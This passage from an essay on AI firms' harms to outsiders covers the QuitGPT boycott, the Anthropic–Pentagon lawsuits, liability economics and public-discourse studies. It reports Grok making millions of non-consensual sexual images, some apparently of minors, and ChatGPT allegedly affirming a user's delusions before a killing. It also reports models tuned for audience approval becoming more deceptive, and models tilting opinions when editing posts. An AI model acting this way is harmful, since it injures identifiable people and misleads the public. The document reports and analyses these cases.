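Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that some consumers left ChatGPT in protest after OpenAI took over from Anthropic on a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks app use, found that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295% more often that day than the day before. Average daily uninstalls from 28 February to 3 March were 200% higher than in the previous 30 days.

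Those figures measure a change in the number of people leaving, not the share of users who left. If one user in a thousand normally deletes an app each day, a 295% rise means about four in a thousand. The campaign, called QuitGPT, claimed more than 1.5 million supporters, according to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users by June. Even if everyone in the campaign had deleted the app for good, they would have been about 0.15% of those users.

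The boycott may have had some lasting effect. *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% on 31 May, its lowest ever. But a share can fall for many reasons, even while the number of users grows, and nobody has shown how much of this fall came from the boycott.

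The episode is evidence that consumers can respond to a company's values even when their own use of the product is unaffected. The Pentagon deal did not change how ChatGPT wrote emails or recipes. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the dispute was front-page news, the issue was easy to understand, and a comparable product was free to download. Motives were also mixed, since American users might themselves be subject to mass surveillance, and some probably wanted to express dislike of the administration. In less publicised cases, users who worry about a model's effects on strangers would first have to find out about those effects.

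The protest also did not change what the military could buy. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for the new contract, which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". The protest brought Anthropic more users, but it could not give the people protected by the company's two limits any control over the replacement.

### Choosing a supplier and punishing one

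Anthropic sued in two courts, under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked, but found that it had gone much further than that to punish Anthropic for publicly criticising it. She also found no evidence that the company could tamper with Claude once it was running on the department's systems. She called the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic a "secondary boycott" that Hegseth had no authority to impose.

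On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a separate designation, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that two of the three judges thought the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's opinions about regulating AI. They also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Lin had examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

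The appeals court's majority wrote that weighing the risks was a matter for the President and the defence secretary. This is a version of the authority objection, applied to the company. Americans elected the President, not Amodei, so the government has a better claim than Anthropic to decide how the military should treat Americans. But winning an election does not settle what the law should allow, and Anthropic's worry was that surveillance law was out of date. People in other countries, against whom autonomous weapons might be used, elected neither the President nor Amodei.

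On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

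Meanwhile, the department kept replacing Claude, which neither court had required it to keep. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete for classified work. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, about two months later than planned because so many of its systems contained Claude. The Korean reporter 정 (2026) relayed that account in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* and added that the department had expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. One supplier's refusal had delayed the department by some months. Whether the military may use AI to watch Americans or to attack without a human decision now depends on the law and on what its other suppliers will accept.

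## Harm to identifiable people, and whether law can make it a cost

Because many buyers will not pay to protect strangers, the buyer-choice view relies on ordinary law to protect them. The law should work best where the victim is a particular person whose rights it already recognises. This was tested in the winter of 2025–26, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexual images of real women for anyone who asked.

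### Undressing strangers on request

Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network. Anyone could reply to a post with a picture, mention the account and ask for an altered version, and Grok would publish the result in the same thread. During December 2025 more and more users asked it to put women into bikinis or remove their clothes. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and the requests multiplied. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

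*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account and 20,000 of the account's images, dated from 25 December to 1 January. Nearly all the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. A Google vision model classed 53% of the images as showing someone in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people as women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. In one thread, a teenager asked for a harmless picture of herself, other users asked for sexual versions, and Grok supplied them. Bouchaud did not claim that the sample represented everything Grok produced.

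Two larger estimates followed. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the nine days, or at least 41% of what it posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised, which implies about 3 million. Its broader definition covered men, children and anyone in swimwear. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the centre did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and invented images.

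The centre's estimate for children is the least precise, because it rests on 101 images in the sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting total as 23,338, but chance variation in the sample alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a separate 24-hour count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The New York Times estimate averages about 8,300 an hour. None of these studies measured consent directly, but their estimates of the scale are fairly close. For comparison, one of the largest earlier sites for such material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

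### What moved the company

On 8 January, X first responded by limiting Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, reported that critics called this "insulting". Subscribers made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). The limit reduced the number of images considerably, and subscribers leave payment details that could help an investigator, much as Mill wanted buyers of poison to leave their names. But the subscription fee was a poor substitute for a charge on harm, because X kept the money and set the fee without regard to what the women lost.

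On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by 13–14 January.

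Public authorities had been applying pressure throughout. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. On 8 January the European Commission ordered the company to preserve its documents about Grok. By 12 January Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened a formal case. The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) notes that X's announcement also came after California's attorney general began investigating xAI.

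Customers gave the company little reason to stop. X's head of product said that a four-day surge in early January had brought the highest engagement in the network's history, though he did not mention the images. Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* described the app's popularity growing along with the uproar. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reported that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January. An analyst told Reuters that X's promotion of Grok was probably the main reason. Social Media Today reported that downloads of the separate Grok app peaked above 20 million in January and fell to about 8.3 million in April, after the restrictions. These figures show that the scandal drove away few customers while it lasted, but not how many people wanted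 the images, since some downloads may have come from curiosity about the scandal.

Apple and Google, which run the app stores, did not step in either. They had removed similar "nudifying" apps, and 28 women's and other advocacy groups asked them to act on Grok, but both still offered it in late January. X's block also covered only Grok's account on X. Reuters found in early February that the chatbot still made such images when asked. In October, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok had still done so even when users said the people shown had not consented. The restriction therefore covered the images that most embarrassed the company but left much of the service that made them in place.

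### A regulator that could reach the network but not the chatbot

Ofcom (2026) opened its case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It asked whether X had assessed the risk before changing its service, taken steps to keep people from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and removed such images quickly.

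On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act covers only services on which users see each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. It does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search websites or databases for its answers and cannot produce pornography. Even when a chatbot is covered, the images it makes without searching the internet are regulated only if other users can see them or if they are pornographic, and for pornographic images the duty is to check the viewer's age. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's own app and website.

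Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and from 6 February creating or requesting one was also a crime in the United Kingdom. A man who asked Grok for a sexual picture of a colleague would break the law, but Ofcom had no power under the Act over the service that made the picture. Age checks would protect children who might see it, but not the colleague. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, could go further, and on the day of Ofcom's statement it began investigating how X and xAI had used personal data.

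AI Forensics described a similar gap in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act covers X but not Grok's website or app. The AI Act regulates how developers build and label AI systems more than what they produce in a given conversation. xAI's terms made users responsible for the output. AI Forensics concluded in January that victims had "no clear path to remedy".

Ofcom's case was still open in the autumn. Its researchers had tested X and Grok with their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints after X fixed a weakness in its age checks, according to the 14 October update of its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had made no findings on whether X broke the law. If Ofcom finds grounds to think X did, it must first issue a provisional notice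 and let the company answer. It can eventually fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised a further update later in the year.

Such fines threaten a large company more than a small foreign one. Griffiths (2026), writing for Ofcom to a House of Lords committee in *Online Safety Act*, said that it can be particularly hard to recover money from overseas sites with no British assets. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's payments or block it, but only while the site is still breaking its duties, so an ignored fine is not enough. This matters because the customers X turns away can go to such sites.

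Jess Asato, a Labour MP, had publicly criticised Musk and Grok before users prompted Grok to make images of her, including a video that she says showed her drugged and prepared for a sexual assault. In June 2026 she sued xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. In July she also asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to prevent further images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her lawyers say that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If the court agrees, the cost would fall on xAI, not only on users she may never find.

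### Suing over what a user did

Asato's complaint is about content the model itself made. The law is less settled when a user commits violence after talking with a model. Plaintiffs have sued over a shooting at Florida State University, a killing in Connecticut and an alleged murder plot in North Carolina.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in a California court that December. It alleges that ChatGPT confirmed her son's delusion that she was spying on him and trying to poison him, and that OpenAI had rushed out a model that was too agreeable. Sycophancy mostly harms the person it flatters, but if the allegations are true, it contributed here to the death of someone else, who had no account to cancel.

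In the Florida case, the plaintiffs say that OpenAI shares responsibility for an attack in April 2025 that killed two people. In a motion filed in September 2026, the company argued that it had no duty to warn. American law generally supports that position, because people usually have no duty to control someone else or to warn that person's victims. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did so. California's highest court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court refused to extend the duty to a case in which a released offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. These rulings do not bind a court in Florida,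 but their reasoning would apply better to Adams, whose son allegedly talked about her, than to people a gunman happened to meet on a campus.

A duty to warn would also be difficult to carry out. Suppose one in a million of a service's billion users is planning violence. A detector that catches 90% of those 1,000 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct alarms and about a million false ones. Staff could review them all, but that would intrude on the privacy of about a million people. Alternatively, the duty could begin only when staff already know of a specific threat. This would be fairer to users, but a company could avoid the duty by not looking for threats.

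The Adams estate's claim relies more on design than on warning. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft allegedly came loose and the car hit another one. California's highest court let the people in the other car rely on the strict rules that protect buyers of defective products. It reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection because, unlike buyers, they cannot inspect the car or choose a reputable maker. The same reasoning applies easily to someone harmed by a model she did not choose.

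But in these cases, unlike that of the drive shaft, a person decided to kill, and courts often refuse to hold a supplier responsible for its customer's crime. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim by relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack, holding that social networks did not assist the attack merely by letting the group use a service that was open to everyone. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal gun sales to drug cartels. Defenders of AI companies can argue that a chatbot is also a service open to everyone, but the comparison fails where the model wrote a reply to a particular user about a particular victim, which neither a social network's hosting nor a gun maker's sale involves.

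Such claims can get past the first stage of a lawsuit. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots he had used. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app was defectively designed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. But the boy was a user, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not decide what a developer owes to people who don't use its product.

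### Liability as a price

Economists treat liability as a price. If H is the harm and q is the chance that a claim over it succeeds, a firm expects to pay q × H. The firm internalises that much of the harm, and competition leads it to pass the cost on to its customers.

In the earlier example, the permissive model was worth 10 a month to each user, the restrained one was worth 9, and each use of the permissive model cost outsiders 3. Liability raises the permissive model's price by 3q, so the user switches to the restrained one only if 10 − 3q is less than 9, which requires q to be above one third.

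| Chance that a claim succeeds | Added to the price | Worth to the user after that | The user chooses | Loss to outsiders without compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | Restrained | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | Restrained | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.4 | Permissive | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Permissive | 3 |

Paying half the cost of the harm is enough to make this user give up the permissive model. But a user who values it at 11 would keep it at q = 0.5, because 11 − 1.5 = 9.5 is more than the 9 they would get from the alternative. With the full harm counted, the permissive model yields only 11 − 3 = 8, which is less than 9.

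The firm pays even less when some victims cannot trace the harm. Suppose 2 of the 3 units of harm fall on fraud victims, who can sometimes show where a letter came from, and 1 falls on readers misled by fake reviews, who cannot trace the reviews. If fraud claims have a 0.4 chance of success, the firm pays 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average, and users stay with the permissive model. If the readers could sue as effectively, the firm would pay 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and users would leave.

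A very large harm has the same effect even when every claim succeeds. Suppose the 3 per user per month is the expected cost of a rare disaster. With a million users, that is 36 million a year, equivalent to a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster costing 36 billion. A firm with assets of 6 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only 6 million a year, or 0.5 per user per month. The restrained model would become the better buy only if the firm had more than 12 billion to lose. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and a start-up that releases a powerful model becomes judgment-proof at a smaller harm than Google does.

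The Grok episode suggests how small q can be when there are many victims. If 900,000 of the images showed real women who had not agreed to them, and each image did £500 of harm, the total harm would be £450 million. If 1,000 of the women sued and each won £20,000, forty times the assumed harm per image, xAI would pay £20 million, less than 5% of the total. Most of the others would not find a lawsuit worth the money and the publicity. A regulator can act for all of them at once, which is why the gap in Ofcom's powers matters.

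Raising q also has drawbacks. A maker should pay only for harm that would not have happened without its model. If that harm is 0.5 but courts charge the maker for the full 3, users give up a model worth 9.5 in total for one worth 9. A maker facing such charges would refuse the nurse who asks about lethal doses, because satisfying her earns it little, while liability for a poisoning could cost it a great deal. Liability also doesn't reward makers for doing good, so it would not move users to the fact-checking model, which had the highest total of the three.

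The user is liable too, but fraudsters and stalkers are often anonymous, abroad or without money. If they expected to pay for all the harm, nobody would need to charge the developer. The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), listed the conditions under which lawsuits alone fail to control risk, including injurers who cannot pay or who escape suit. Lawsuits have an advantage where the firm knows its own risks better than an official does. Shavell thought that many activities need both liability and regulation, and AI models seem to be among them, because developers know more about their models than regulators do and victims often cannot find or prove the cause of their loss.

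### Making the award larger

If only some claims succeed, courts could raise the award in those that do. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell worked out in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that when a firm escapes liability in some cases, the award should equal the harm, H, divided by the chance of being held liable, q. With q = 0.2 the award would be 5H, and the firm would again expect to pay 0.2 × 5H = H. The court would have to know q, which depends on how many victims never came forward.

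The legal scholar Gabriel Weil applied the idea to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil is concerned with disasters so large that no firm could pay for them and there might be no court left to order payment. He proposes that courts charge for that risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same danger did limited harm. He would also hold developers of dangerous systems liable without proof of carelessness, known as strict liability, and require them to carry insurance.

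In the disaster example, the firm can pay 6 billion of a possible 36 billion loss. At a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year, the unpaid 30 billion is an expected loss of 30 million a year. Suppose the same cause also has a 1-in-10 chance each year of producing a smaller accident with 5 million of damage. If a court would add 300 million in punitive damages for that accident, the firm would expect to pay 0.1 × 300 million = 30 million more a year, which closes the gap. The firm would then have a reason to remove the danger before any disaster, and the court could impose the damages after a small accident, as long as the firm was solvent.

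The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are an obstacle to Weil's proposal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution, and a 300 million award would be 60 times the 5 million in compensation. At nine times, the award would be 45 million. The firm would then expect to pay 11 million a year, made up of 6 million for the disaster, 4.5 million in punitive damages and 0.5 million in compensation. That is about 0.92 per user per month, just short of the 1 that would make users switch. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. Weil's proposal would do much the same, except that the injuries have not yet happened. A statute that fixed the amounts in advance might meet some of these objections. There may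 also be no small accident before the large one, or its cause may be different. And juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, on which experts disagree by factors of a thousand.

Requiring the firm to insure against the whole 36 billion would address the problem of limited assets. The premium would have to cover at least 36 million a year, which would raise the price of the permissive model by the full 3. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model and to charge less for a safer one. This works for cars because insurers have records of millions of accidents, which are mostly independent of each other. They have no such record for disasters caused by AI, and one faulty model could injure people in every country on the same day. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in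 January 2026, so some insurers may prefer to avoid the risk.

The nuclear industry is a precedent for compulsory insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common pool. The law limits what they owe beyond that, which made the industry insurable but leaves the largest losses with the public. Compulsory insurance for AI would also favor OpenAI over newcomers, who would find a large premium harder to pay, and buyer choice depends on newcomers. California and several other states forbid insurance against punitive damages, so they would have to change their laws before Weil's plan, which combines the two, could work there.

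### Agents that bargain over side effects

Krier would prefer a price that the people affected set themselves. In his main example, your child has asthma, so your personal agent announces a higher price for diesel lorries entering your street. A delivery lorry's agent then decides whether to pay you and your neighbours or take another route. If a neighbour is in labour, the other agents drop their prices to let her through. Coase's argument requires bargaining to cost nothing, and Krier thinks agents could make it nearly free by identifying the affected people and their preferences, and by holding the payment until both sides have done their part.

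Krier's proposal is most attractive for side effects that harm many people slightly, which are the hardest for courts to deal with. No single reader of a fake review would sue, for example. Krier imagines the AI agents of 10,000 residents instantly forming a coalition and naming one price for a factory's extra pollution. To deal with residents who demand absurd sums, he proposes a bargaining club in which each resident privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He says nobody would gain by padding their figure, because everyone receives the same price and an excessive demand may prevent a deal.

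Whether residents have reason to enter their true minimums depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three residents would accept minimum payments of 1, 2 and 3. If all must agree and all receive the same amount, the price has to be at least 3 each, or 9 in total. If the developer would pay up to 12, the third resident can enter 3.5 and get it. Fixing the price without looking at anyone's entry would prevent this, but the price would sometimes be too high or too low, and a deal that everyone wanted would be lost. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). When a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary arrangement can secure every worthwhile deal without money from outside. Faster agents do not remove this obstacle, because each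 side still has reason to hide its valuation.

Krier concedes that the starting allocation of rights, which he leaves to democratic politics, affects who gets rich and what people can afford to ask. People also tend to demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. The fake image of a neighbour shows why the starting allocation matters. The user valued the image at 50, and it did her 40 of harm. If the law lets him make it, she must pay him at least 50 to stop, which is more than the harm, so she would rather suffer it. Anyone who learned that women would pay to prevent such pictures could also make money by threatening to make them.

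In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished rights that others may take only with the holder's agreement from rights that others may violate if they pay damages set by a court. A woman's control over sexual pictures of herself belongs in the first group, and protecting it requires no bargaining. Nearly every request made to Grok in a reply appeared under someone else's post, so the system could have identified whose photograph it might be altering and refused unless she agreed.

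Other victims cannot bargain, even through software agents, because nobody has told them or the agents about the harm in advance. A gunman does not warn the people he will shoot, and a fraudster does not announce his plan to a pensioner's agent and ask her price. Krier concedes that nobody can bargain with a person planning a catastrophe. The same is true of much smaller crimes, because bargaining requires the person who causes the harm to come forward.

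Such an agreement also requires someone to make the user pay. In Krier's example, the lorry company pays the fee because a court would enforce the agreement and the lorry is easy to see. Other people cannot easily see a model that a user runs on his own computer. His agent has a reason to offer payment only if he expects to lose more than that by being caught, and his expected loss is again q × H.

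## Effects on shared public discourse

Lawsuits and bargains both require a victim who can identify a loss. People who read padded comments or repeat a false figure from a friend's post usually cannot. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) measured a small loss of this kind. In the study, 680 Americans in groups of five held three ten-minute online discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help, and the others had one of four tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies.

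Participants liked the tools, rating their willingness to use them on existing social media at 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5 on average. Comments averaged 29 words in the groups with the chat assistant, against 19 in the groups without AI. But participants with the assistant or the conversation starters found other people's comments less informative and lower in quality, and dislikes rose with all four tools. No tool improved the discussion for its readers. Some of these readers were also users, since 94% of those who had the assistant tried it. However, Møller and colleagues report that AI also lowered the quality of the conversation that followed, even among people who were not using it.

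### Models tuned to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou tested whether training a model to win over an audience also makes it less truthful. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic products, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, each played by GPT-4o mini with a different life story, commented on both versions and chose one.

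El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. The first used only the versions that most of the audience preferred. The second, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards they used GPT-4o to check the models' texts about 1,024 new items per task for false or harmful content. The models had instructions throughout to stay truthful.

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. No real sales or votes took place. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untuned model, so 6.3 means the simulated customers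 chose the tuned version about 56.3% of the time.

The sales and election pairings also combine results from different training runs. In the sales task, the 6.3-point gain comes from Llama trained only on preferred pitches, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9 points. In the election task, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama with text feedback, but the 22.3% and 12.5% figures come from Qwen trained only on preferred statements, which gained 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run, Qwen with text feedback. The table gives matched results for text feedback, in percent.

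| Measure | Qwen untuned | Qwen tuned | Llama untuned | Llama tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: contests won | 49.5 | 50.5 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: contests won | 47.0 | 53.0 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: contests won | 42.5 | 57.5 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
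| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's social media result is more serious, with about 31 more posts per thousand containing disinformation, but Llama produced about 22 fewer. The two models' relative changes average to an 80% rise, but their average disinformation rate rose only 9%, from 4.7% to 5.2%.

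Some of the errors are also more serious than others. In one social media example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the tuned model wrote 80. In a sales example, the tuned model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned the material. El and Zou checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's verdict in 88 of them.

El and Zou's election results depend on how they describe the simulated voters. When they gave the simulated people an age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood instead of a life story, the average change in election disinformation was zero. Populism still rose by 19%, and sales misrepresentation by 18%. But whether populism is a harm is a political question. One tuned model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", and some voters would consider that a fair description.

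El and Zou also asked real people to compare sales texts from the untuned Llama and the version with text feedback. In 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, participants said the tuned text would make them more likely to buy. This is good evidence that text that wins over simulated customers also appeals to real ones. But nobody measured whether readers believed or repeated a false claim, so the harm to the public is inferred from the texts.

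*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports that one small model planting false claims could mislead larger models in a simulated network, though implausible claims spread less easily. But nobody appears to have measured on a large scale how often people pass a model's false answers on to non-users.

### The same tilt in many people's posts

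Accurate text can also change what a community thinks if it always leans the same way. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine models human-written posts on disputed subjects such as abortion, feminism and gun control. They told the models to improve the writing and keep its meaning, then scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). All the models shifted the opinions expressed on some topics. On posts collected from Twitter, Google's Gemma 3 moved the average score towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

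To see how such edits might spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a standard model of social influence, in which each person repeatedly averages an original opinion with the opinions other people express. Let λ be the weight a person gives to the original opinion. An edit turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)ν, where ν is the opinion the AI pulls towards and m is between 0 and 1. If everyone is equally stubborn, everyone's posts go through the AI and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion x̄ eventually moves by

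(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × (1 − m)(ν − x̄).

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − x̄), is the shift from editing everyone's opinion once. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4, the AI pulls towards 0.8, and m is 0.9. One round of edits moves the average by 0.04. The lasting shift is larger because people respond to edited posts and the AI then edits their responses. It is about 0.076 when λ is 0.3 and about 0.19 when λ is 0.1. The shift of 0.19 takes the average to 0.59, so a population that was mildly against becomes mildly in favour.

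Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 accounts, with 60% of users letting the AI edit their posts. The final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The study measured how models edit posts, but it only simulated how people would respond, including the 40% who didn't use the AI. Real writers may also reject edits that change their meaning.

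Models that flatter their users could instead push opinions apart. In *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, Joshi (2024) makes a theoretical argument that a personal assistant has a commercial reason to keep confirming what its owner already thinks, and warns of a "filter bubble of one". *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated groups in which a model instructed to be neutral pulled opinions towards the middle. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared how people changed their minds in 4,088 AI conversations and in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss an issue after receiving balanced information. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction in both, and the shifts differed little between six AI models, but the study covered only the people who had the conversations. Whether AI brings opinions together or drives them apart therefore seems to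 depend partly on how readily the model agrees with its users, which is a value that buyers choose.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

A programmer who asks a chatbot about an error message gets an answer at once, and nobody else sees it. Ten years ago she might have asked on Stack Overflow, a public site for programming questions, where the answer would have helped others with the same problem. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, analysed more than two million questions posted there between 2020 and 2025, and had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 of them. The share of basic questions fell from 33.5% before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

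*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) found that people who had mainly asked questions asked fewer, and people who had mainly answered them wrote fewer answers. They point out that the community doesn't check private AI answers, and that these answers aren't kept in a searchable archive.

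All of this evidence concerns what people post, so the effect on non-users is an inference. It may be modest, because Han and colleagues found that the fall in easy questions was concentrated in subjects the site already covered well, where another beginner's question adds little. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* notes that the same reasoning may now take place in private chats and company wikis. People without access to those, however, cannot read it.

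Suppose a chatbot's answer is worth 10 to the person asking and a forum's slower answer is worth 6. If 200 later readers would each gain 0.05 from the public thread, the forum produces 16 in total and the chatbot 10, but the user still picks the chatbot. If 160 of those readers can get the same answer from a chatbot themselves, the thread helps only the other 40, so the forum's total is 8 and asking privately is better overall. Losing public threads mainly harms people without a good model, or everyone if the models lack new public material to train on.

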